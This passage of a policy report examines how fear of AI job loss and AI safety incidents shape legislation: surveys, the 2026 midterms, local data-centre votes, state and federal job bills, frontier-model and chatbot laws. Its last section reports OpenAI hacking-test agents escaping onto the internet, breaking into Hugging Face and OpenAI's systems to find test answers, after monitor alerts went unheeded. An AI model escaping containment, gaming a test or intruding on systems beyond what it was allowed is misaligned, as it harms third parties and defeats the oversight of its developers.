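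In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) found a much stronger response when they told workers about their own occupation. They first asked 4,284 people in the American labour force how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation within ten years. The average answer was 35 per cent. They then told some of them the average estimate that people in the same occupation had given in a 2020 survey, so some learned that their risk might be higher than they had thought, and others that it might be lower.

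Workers who received bad news wanted higher income taxes and a larger basic income. Among those who saw a figure at least 50 percentage points above their own estimate, the preferred tax rate rose by 4 points and the preferred basic income roughly doubled. Workers with bad news also supported government-funded retraining more, but were no more interested in retraining themselves. They became more likely to say they would join a union and less likely to say they would vote in the next presidential election. Lower turnout would make it harder for threatened workers to push a law through Congress, though what people say about a future election doesn't reliably predict whether they will vote.

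*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some respondents read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from a fictitious politician. In the control group, who read no statement, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce employment and 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene.

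The pessimistic statement increased the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, while the optimistic one reduced it by 2.6 points. But people found it harder to say what politicians should do. Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly, and by about the same amount whichever statement people had read. The tone made a clearer difference to support for a tax on robots, which was higher among readers of the pessimistic statement.

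Battiston and colleagues also offered everyone a choice of petitions on the website Change.org. Almost 43 per cent said they intended to sign one, but only about 3 per cent did. Just over half of those who signed chose the balanced petition. The paper's subtitle says that politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation. But the fall the paper highlights, about 3 percentage points in willingness to sign, followed the optimistic and balanced statements, so it is weak evidence that warnings about job loss discourage people from signing.

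### Why the experiments differ

Menon and Zhang gave people a forecast date for the whole economy. A nurse could believe it and still expect her own hospital to need her. Golin and Rauh gave workers an estimate of the risk to their own occupation and compared it with their own guess. Most of the effects came from people who learned that the risk was higher than they had thought, so a study that averages over everyone could easily miss those effects. Golin and Rauh also asked people to name a tax rate and a sum of money, so someone who already supported a basic income could still show a change by asking for a larger one.

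The petition results measure whether people act on an opinion, which is a separate step from forming one. A speech about the economy can persuade people that something should be done without persuading them to open the petition's web page.

If this explanation is right, forecasts of mass unemployment will do little to change what voters want, but actual layoffs in their own line of work could change it a lot. Nobody has tested this with AI layoffs. All three experiments also measured views before 2025, when people had less experience of what AI could do.

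It is less clear what kind of law frightened workers would want. The workers in Golin and Rauh's study asked for taxes and benefits, which fits the history of compensatory rules such as Trade Adjustment Assistance. But Battiston and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. Those workers became more supportive of an automation tax and AI regulation, but not of ordinary redistribution. Perhaps workers think about their income when given a percentage and about the machine when shown a video. Neither study measured support for testing models for dangerous capabilities, so the workers who wanted regulation may have had something else in mind.

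Battiston and colleagues also cite research by Borwein and others, who found that offshoring increases support for candidates who promise to protect workers more than automation and AI do. Voters' preferences may therefore partly explain why legislators have restricted imports more readily than machines.

### Job loss and extinction as messages

A British trial from March 2026 comes closest to comparing fears about jobs and danger directly. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest and public opinion, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harm scored highest at 100, job loss scored 58 and human extinction scored lowest at 14. The scores are not percentages of people.

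The trial suggests that job loss is a better subject than extinction for a petition or a protest, and that the environment is better than either. It is weaker evidence of which rules people would accept. A voter who wouldn't march against extinction might still want an off switch, as most people in the AI Policy Institute's poll did. Danger also includes hacking and fraud, and a message about those might do better than one about extinction. Americans may also react differently from the British adults in the trial, particularly to environmental harm, because fights over data centres have become so prominent in the United States.

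More than a quarter of the people in the British trial signed a real petition, compared with about 3 per cent in the study by Battiston and colleagues. A gap that large suggests that a petition's wording, and the effort needed to sign it, can matter as much as its subject.

In a study of about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Campaigners sometimes worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi found no sign of this among individual voters, though Congress may be different.

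### Did AI decide the midterms?

In the November 2026 elections, which gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress, over half of voters considered AI data centres a major factor in their vote, according to exit polls (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). Yet in an October poll for NBC News, only 3 per cent called them the most important issue facing the country (Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026). When Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked after the election what had driven people's votes, AI came last with 1 per cent (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

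These results are compatible because a voter can call several issues a major factor but name only one as the most important. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters chose the economy and about three in ten the state of democracy. The poll covered about 80,000 voters across all 50 states, so sampling error hardly matters. Reason argues that data centres belong partly under the economy, because voters' main objection is that they may raise electricity prices. That is fair, but it makes data centres an issue of living costs rather than job loss or catastrophe.

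Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, goes further in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), citing the exit polls and the local votes on data centres as proof that candidates who promised AI rules won. She says Americans want to know who is responsible if an AI agent hurts them, and whether their jobs will exist in five years. The essay is part of a series on the 2028 election by Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Transformer headlined its own poll "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown", but people could want a slowdown because they fear for their jobs or because they fear AI will harm them.

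The exit polls don't show that AI rules won seats. Most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats, but many of them would have done so anyway in a year when Trump was unpopular. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted 13 strong supporters of AI among the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the following day. Without the same count for Republicans who won, we can't tell whether supporting AI hurt them. Reason says that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Democrats struggled to stand out because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres.

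Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors, and its rival Public First spent more than $50 million through affiliated groups in nearly 50 races. Their advertisements largely avoided AI, as Curi reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026), presumably because both thought other subjects would win more votes. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, was one exception among the candidates. He called AI the most important issue of the election and wanted to ban superintelligence, but he tied AI to jobs and affordability when he spoke to voters.

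Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek event that young union members in Michigan feared AI would close off the careers they were just starting. He admitted that policymakers did not yet have strong answers for how to respond. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had become part of the campaign before there was a convincing proposal to address it.

Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. This finding may matter more to Congress than the 1 per cent. If voters want a crackdown but will not base their vote on it, members of Congress can act without much fear of losing votes, but they have little reason to write one particular kind of law. That would give lobbyists and committee staff more room to choose the details.

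### The votes against data centres

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as on large centres only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
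| Zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning or another step towards construction | 6 | Rejected |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Rejected |

These places were not a random sample, since measures tend to reach the ballot where a developer has plans or opponents have organised. Ohio alone had 21 of them. But in a national Gallup survey in May, seven in ten Americans also opposed having an AI data centre in their own community. In October, 71 per cent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building new ones (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

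Trapnell lists the worries as water and electricity demand, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and strain on local grids. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental organisers had campaigned about for years. None of these objections depends on what the computers in a data centre are doing. A factory that used as much power and water could provoke the same opposition, although it would probably employ more people.

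Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks wider anxiety about AI also influenced how people saw data centres. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, heard some support for this in focus groups. People called them "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Mamo thought voters were angry mainly because they felt they were losing control of the world around them. A vote against a data centre could therefore be partly a vote about jobs, or even about runaway AI. Researchers could measure how much by asking some people about an AI data centre and others about a plant that uses as much water and makes as much noise but has no connection to AI.

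Data centres also suit local politics unusually well because each has an address, a planning application and neighbours. Their harm therefore falls on the kind of definable place that Birkland's theory requires. A town can't hold a referendum on the decline of an occupation or the testing of a model in San Francisco. The ballot measures show how people voted on data centres, but voters might have been just as decisive about layoffs or model testing if those had been on the ballot.

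A local ban gives little protection against job loss or catastrophe, because the developer can build in another county and offices in the town can still use the software. If enough places refused, a shortage of computing power might slow AI down, but 20 local bans and moratoria are far from enough. Some communities want the investment, and Mamo warned against treating the votes as a mandate for a national ban.

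### Children's safety

Parents' fears about chatbots are another reason for AI rules that doesn't fit well under either jobs or danger. Families sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over the deaths of teenagers who had used them. The company later barred under-18s from open-ended chats, and in 2025 California passed the first state law on companion chatbots.

A teenager's death after such conversations could count as a safety incident under a broad definition. But parents can demand age limits and safer products without having a view on whether AI will cause mass unemployment or escape human control. Almost everyone also wants to protect the victims, and their families can sue a specific company.

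Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, said at the Newsweek event that he understood the idea of starting with children but feared that legislating issue by issue would be too slow. He wanted Congress to "go big", with product liability rules and a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before release.

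## How much AI law has job loss produced so far?

Job loss has produced very little AI law in the United States so far. By early December 2026, three states had made rules requiring employers to say whether AI caused a layoff. Congress had considered many bills but enacted none. Job losses from AI are hard to find in national statistics, so most of the bills address losses that legislators expect.

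### How many jobs has AI cost?

The best-known count of job cuts attributed to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tracks the cuts that American employers announce. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI between January and November 2026, or 21 per cent of all the cuts announced, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). The figure for the same months of 2025 was 54,694.

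The rise in AI's share overstates the trend, because total job cuts fell. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that employers announced 692,510 cuts of all kinds in those eleven months, 41 per cent fewer than a year earlier. More than half of the drop came from government, which had made huge cuts in 2025. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the same AI cuts would have made up about 12 per cent of it. Even so, the number of cuts blamed on AI more than doubled.

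The monthly figures are erratic. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). A few large announcements can cause a jump like that. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, partly through automation. Challenger counts planned cuts, so a single month's figure can include jobs that will disappear over several years, some of them through retirement.

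The cuts blamed on AI also amount to less than 1 per cent of American layoffs and dismissals, which have exceeded 1.5 million in a typical month in recent years.

An employer's stated reason for a layoff is weak evidence of its cause. A company that over-hired or is losing customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Another may not mention AI, to avoid a dispute with its staff. Some companies are cutting jobs to pay for AI or because they hope it will do the work, not because it already does. Layoff counts also leave out the people whom companies would have hired without AI.

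Economists have therefore looked for AI's effects without relying on what employers say. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with, then checked whether vacancies fell further, or more people lost their jobs, in the most exposed occupations as AI spread. The estimates suggested fewer vacancies and more unemployment, but none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The margins of error were narrow enough to rule out anything close to mass displacement.

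Hartley and colleagues say two other 2026 studies fit this result, one of unemployment insurance claims in California and one of job postings. They also cite several papers that found losses among young and entry-level workers. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), the economist Liya Palagashvili told a Senate hearing in July that the data on young workers in exposed fields looked more like slower hiring than layoffs, and that some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models came out.

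Comparing occupations would miss a loss that affected all of them about equally. The paper also dates from July 2026, before the autumn's announcements, and AI has kept improving since. The paper is good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment by the time the main job bills appeared, but it can't rule out smaller losses or losses that are only beginning.

The newest figures don't show whether AI is reducing employment. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4 per cent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). A change of 6,000 is well within the survey's margin of error, and unemployment can fall because people stop looking for work. Both AI and inflation, which had reached 3.8 per cent in October, may have contributed to the weak hiring. In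 November, employers blamed market and economic conditions for a third of their cuts and AI for 28 per cent, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

### What have the states enacted?

The three state rules build on the notices that employers must already give before large layoffs. New York and California have their own versions of the WARN Act, while Connecticut's rule applies to notices under the federal Act.

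| State | Takes effect | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 2025 | Employers must disclose in a layoff notice whether AI is a reason |
| Connecticut | October 2026 | Notices must cover whether job cuts are connected to AI or other new technology; employers must tell applicants when they use AI in hiring |
| California | July 2027 | Employers must give notice if AI is responsible for a mass layoff, relocation or termination; the state must publish a quarterly summary |

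New York's rule has been in place longest, but in its first year no employer filed a notice citing AI. Giella points out that either AI wasn't driving layoffs or employers weren't reporting it accurately. The second seems more likely for at least some employers, since companies across the country were announcing tens of thousands of AI-related cuts and New York is one of the states with the most layoffs. A company can benefit from mentioning AI to its shareholders but gains nothing by reporting it to the state Labor Department. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

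California's law, SB 951, places more duties on the state. Besides the quarterly summary, officials must study how AI affects hiring and the workplace. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2026 along with three other bills on AI at work. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it, which fits the earlier pattern of unions uniting workers with scattered job losses behind a single demand. But the federation did not get a limit on layoffs. None of the three states gives displaced workers money or lets officials refuse a job cut, and the only cost to employers is the paperwork.

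### What has Congress proposed?

The federal bills are more varied, and some would cost a great deal more. The table covers the main ones.

| Proposal | When it applies | What it does | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Every quarter | Requires reports on AI-related job changes | Listed companies and federal agencies | In committee; introduced in the Senate in November 2025 and the House in June 2026 |
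| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Continuously, and at mass layoffs | Improves federal data; requires disclosure | Taxpayers, plus paperwork for employers | Senate hearing in July 2026 |
| AI Workforce Training Act | When an employer trains staff in AI | Gives the employer a tax credit | Taxpayers and the employer | Introduced |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar) | At once, with higher rates if unemployment rises | Taxes AI and pays for jobs | Large AI companies | In two House committees |
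| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly) | As AI changes the economy | Sets up a trust fund for workers | Companies that benefit most from AI | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (Wyden) | When a worker loses a job, with longer help in a downturn | Extends unemployment benefits | Mainly the taxes that fund unemployment insurance | Put forward in October 2026 |

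Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Bills to measure the problem and train workers

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the research institute GovAI, identifies six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly aimed to assess or address AI's effects on jobs. They mostly proposed better data and support for training. The first three bills in the table are among the six, and all three have sponsors from both parties. The fourth, the Economy of the Future Commission Act, also has sponsors from both parties. It would bring together members of Congress, academics and industry experts to recommend ways to help workers adapt, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Lawmakers Eye Coordinated Strategy for AI Workforce Development*.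 Congress created a similar commission on automation in 1964. The other two are the Workforce of the Future Act and the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act.

The Clarity Act is the simplest of the six. Listed companies and federal agencies would report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter (Workplace Privacy Report, 2025). The government would have 180 days from the law's enactment to write rules extending the requirement to some private companies. The bill's Republican sponsor, Josh Hawley, justified it with a forecast that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within five years. One of the House sponsors, Sara Jacobs, was more cautious, saying that nobody yet knows "when, how or to what extent" AI will change the workforce.

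The PREPARE Act relies more on the government's own statisticians. It would add questions on AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub in the Labor Department and track how workers move between affected jobs. Employers would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, but sharing data on their use of AI would be voluntary. Palagashvili suggested adding each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already send to the government. That would show which jobs were shrinking without asking employers to explain why, an approach that has produced no answers in New York.

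The Training Act would give companies a tax credit for 30 per cent of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The courses would cover subjects such as machine learning and prompt engineering (writing instructions for AI). The credit could help workers who keep their jobs, but it would also subsidise AI adoption.

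GovAI questions both parts of this agenda. It is unsure whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI or identify the workers likely to lose their jobs. It also warns that pilots, grants and tax credits might grow too slowly if AI displaced people faster than earlier technologies did. Its review recommends stronger unemployment insurance and policies that expand as the damage grows, which is roughly what Wyden and Casar proposed later in the year.

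### Casar's tax on tokens

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to tax AI companies and spend the money on creating jobs. The tax would be based partly on tokens, the small pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that language models read and write. AI companies already count tokens to bill their business customers.

Each year a company would work out two amounts and pay the larger. At the starting rates, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, these are:

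- 2 per cent of the fair market value of the tokens its models process;
- 3 per cent of what it receives for AI services, including certain dealings with related companies.

Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from AI services and processes tokens worth $12 billion, because some of its users pay nothing. Its tax would be $240 million based on revenue and $300 million based on token value, so it would owe the larger amount, $300 million. The token calculation would produce the larger bill only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the company's revenue. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar said he included both measures to stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

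The starting rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 per cent, and they increase when unemployment is higher. The bill uses the U-4 measure of unemployment, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them. U-4 is usually a few tenths of a point higher than the headline rate, so at the November figure of 4 per cent, companies would pay the lowest rates.

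All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration. The agency would give grants to local governments, schools, charities and others to hire people in 17 areas, including child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to come with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave, and a human would have to do the main work. If each job cost $60,000 a year, the company in the example would pay for 5,000 of them. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026), Casar argues that training alone would not be enough.

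He also wants the tax to slow job losses. Employers pay tax on wages but not on AI, which he says amounts to a tax break for automating a job. Critics warn that his tax would slow AI adoption, and he replies that this is "a feature as much as a bug".

At the starting rates, though, the tax would hardly slow automation. An employer pays about $3,800 a year in payroll taxes on a clerk who earns $50,000. If an AI service could do the clerk's work for $5,000, the tax on it would be $150. The higher rates would narrow that gap, but only after unemployment had risen. Because the formula counts all unemployment, whatever the cause, AI companies would also pay more in an ordinary recession.

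Economists on the left and right have objected to AI-specific taxes, mostly because they single out one technology. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution say in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) that a specific tax on AI "would likely do far less than its supporters hope". They would rather change how the government taxes all capital income, since much of the gain from AI will probably go to investors. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning think tank, also favours broader reform.

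Timing is a separate disagreement. The Tax Foundation, which generally favours lower taxes, argues that there is no evidence of massive disruption and that it is misguided to design policy as if it were imminent. Casar says he would much rather prepare for a jobs crisis that never comes than be unprepared for one that does. The bill's low starting rates partly answer the Tax Foundation, because the bill would cost AI companies relatively little if the crisis never came. But they don't answer the objection that a tax on one technology is a poor way to share its gains.

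The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) has made little progress. Casar introduced it on 6 August, and the House referred it to two committees. Its three cosponsors are all Democrats. Senator Bernie Sanders also wants AI companies to share their gains, but he has proposed going much further, with a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give the public a stake in the companies.

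### Kelly's trust fund and Wyden's longer benefits

Senator Mark Kelly's bill would also make companies provide a permanent source of money for workers, jobseekers and whole communities as the economy changes, according to his *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Charging the companies that benefit most from AI is different from charging those that sell it, since a bank that replaces its call centre may gain more from a model than the developer does. But a bank's gains from AI are much harder to measure than a developer's sales.

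Senator Ron Wyden's bill would build on unemployment insurance, which already exists in every state. It would provide benefits for up to 52 weeks in a severe downturn and a "jobseeker's allowance" for people the system usually leaves out, such as gig workers. Blake reports that a new programme called Transition Wages would provide up to 26 additional weeks of support for people who retrain after losing a job to technological change.

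Much of this plan predates the fear of AI. In April 2021, Wyden and Senator Michael Bennet proposed benefits that would automatically last up to 52 weeks in a downturn, according to a labour-law blog post by Ulin (2021). Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) used the pandemic to justify a later version. In 2026 the justification became AI. Kingdon would recognise this as an old proposal attached to a new problem. The change of justification isn't a reason to reject the proposal, since longer benefits would help people who lost jobs to AI as much as those who lost them to a virus.

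Wyden's bill covers both ordinary benefits, which don't depend on why a job disappeared, and Transition Wages, which would. Officials would therefore have to decide which layoffs were due to technology. A similar test kept almost everyone out of Trade Adjustment Assistance in the 1960s.

American unemployment is also far below the 8.5 per cent threshold for 52 weeks of benefits. Since 1984, it has reached that level only after the 2008 financial crisis and early in the pandemic. A rise from 4 per cent to 8.5 per cent would mean more than seven million more people out of work, about fifty times the number of job cuts that employers blamed on AI through November. AI could ruin a single occupation, or the prospects of one year's graduates, without raising the national rate nearly that far.

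Wyden has a separate plan to tax data centre operators and end several of their tax breaks, with some of the money going to displaced workers. He put it forward alongside the benefits bill (Bramwell, 2026, *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*). The combination makes political sense after the local votes against data centres, because it pairs help for workers with a tax on something unpopular. The Tax Foundation warns that such measures could push data centre investment overseas.

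Wyden's bills had little chance in a Republican-controlled Senate. But he is the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, which handles taxes and unemployment insurance, and is in line to chair it in January. President Trump could still veto anything that passed.

### Germany and China

Some other countries put more of the burden on the employer. In Germany, elected works councils represent a company's employees. Since 2021, German law has explicitly required employers to inform the council when they plan to use AI, and the council can call in an expert at the company's expense to assess it. A much older rule covers companies with more than 20 employees that introduce fundamentally new ways of working. The council can't forbid job cuts, but if the change would put staff at a serious disadvantage, it can demand a "social plan", which usually requires the employer to provide severance pay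 or retraining. If the two sides can't agree on a plan, a conciliation board can impose one.

In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities published a case about a man who had collected map data by hand until his company automated the work with AI. The company abolished his department and dismissed him, relying on a clause in Chinese labour law that covers major changes in circumstances. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful, reasoning that the company had chosen to adopt the technology and could not pass the risk on to its employee. Published cases of this kind guide later decisions in China but don't bind them.

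The ruling gives Chinese employers a reason to attribute dismissals to something other than AI. New York employers avoid mentioning AI even though admitting its role carries no legal penalty, so a rule with a penalty could make employers' stated reasons even less reliable. The goals of collecting honest data and making employers pay may therefore conflict.

### Is fear ahead of the evidence?

American legislators have proposed job bills well before any measured job loss from AI. In the early 1960s, Congress passed the retraining law after unemployment had peaked at 7.1 per cent. The job bills of 2026 appeared when unemployment was between about 4 and 4.5 per cent. Their sponsors relied largely on predictions, especially those of AI companies. Casar's office cited a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could bring unemployment to levels not seen since the Great Depression.

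Many workers share the fear. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, the average American worker put the chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20 per cent. People who used AI at work were more worried than those who didn't, and those who used it for more hours worried more. They may be learning from experience what the software can do, so their fear could be an early warning of job losses that don't yet show up in employment statistics. They could also be mistaken, because a worker who sees AI write a good report doesn't see whether the company still needs someone to check it.

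The election probably mattered too. Casar introduced his bill in August, Kelly in late September and Wyden eleven days before the election. All three were in the minority party and unlikely to pass a law before then, so the bills were also a way to show voters what Democrats would do with a majority. What they do in 2027 will better show how much they want these laws.

Fear of job losses has so far led to new bills and inexpensive disclosure rules, but not to a law that makes anyone pay. The measures with support from both parties mostly collect information or help with training, while Democrats and their allies have proposed the large transfers of money. Casar's bill is the only major one that openly aims to slow the adoption of AI, and it would barely do so while unemployment is low. No measure in the table would stop an employer from replacing its staff with software. The bills therefore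 look much like the laws that followed earlier job losses, except that Casar and Kelly would charge the companies that profit, whereas Congress has usually charged taxpayers.

Job provisions could also pass as part of a broader law. In June 2026 a House Republican and a House Democrat released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers layoffs and the monitoring of AI's effects on work, as well as the safety of frontier models and limits on state AI laws, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*. If Congress passed such a bill after a bad year for employment, job loss would have helped produce safety rules unrelated to jobs.

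## How much AI law have safety incidents produced so far?

Safety incidents have so far led to state rules for companion chatbots and to many federal bills, but to no federal statute. The European Union, California and New York adopted the main laws on frontier AI before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and those laws did not follow an earlier accident.

### Laws that came before the accidents

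The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put safety duties on the companies that develop the most capable models. All three identify those models partly by how many arithmetic operations were used to train them.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Much the same as in California |
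| Main duties | Test models, reduce large-scale risks, keep models secure | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
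| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to protect safety and fundamental rights, and to stop member states from writing 27 different sets of rules. The debate did include a scandal in which Dutch tax officials, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. But that scandal is relevant to the Act's rules for public agencies, not to those for frontier models, which the first draft barely mentioned. The EU added the frontier rules after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. A popular product therefore changed the law's content without any deaths, much as the Elixir deaths changed the American drug law of 1938.

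California passed SB 53 on the basis of forecasts and expert advice. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to test their models, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them for serious harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked for the expert report that preceded SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that state bills after the veto focused more on transparency and less on liability. New York's law also became milder. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that it be rewritten to resemble California's law.

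These laws show that safety law can pass without a disaster, but they also suggest that stricter law is harder to pass without one. California and New York mostly imposed duties to publish and report, while the stricter drafts failed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes published safety frameworks as an emerging consensus, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. The EU went further without an accident, but it has long regulated products before they cause harm, and it has few frontier developers of its own to object.

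### Chatbots and the deaths of young users

California's SB 243 is the closest thing to an accident-driven AI law. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October and then campaigned for the bill, which State Senator Steve Padilla introduced in January 2025. While the legislature was considering it, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over their son's conversations with ChatGPT before his suicide. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

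The deaths clearly influenced the text. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which has no other role in regulating technology. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The company must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. People harmed by a violation can sue.

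But even after the deaths, not every proposal became law. Padilla's original bill would also have restricted reward features that keep users engaged, but legislators removed that part. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said the bill could amount to a ban on minors using companion chatbots. As with the drug laws, the provisions that survived were those that addressed the harm most directly and burdened the industry least.

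Congress also has bills on the subject, including one that Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced in June 2026 that would require safer designs and parental settings (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026). State chatbot laws also look safer from federal interference than state laws on frontier developers. The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *US Federal* that the Great American AI Act, the draft federal law of June 2026, could override three state laws on frontier developers but would leave the chatbot laws alone. Sympathy for the victims may be part of the reason, although the draft also distinguishes generally between developing a model and deploying it.

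### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack in a closed environment, and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse hacking requests. On 9 July the models got out onto the open internet, and two days later they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that the models were looking for the answers to the test. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face.

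*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also broke into OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models that other companies download, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The known harm was therefore stolen data and a large clean-up, with no reported injuries.

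There were warning signs before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. The company also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their surroundings.

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the attack as a security problem and later as a case of misalignment. The difference matters for legislation because Congress could answer a security failure with better cybersecurity rules, while misalignment calls for rules on how companies train and test models.

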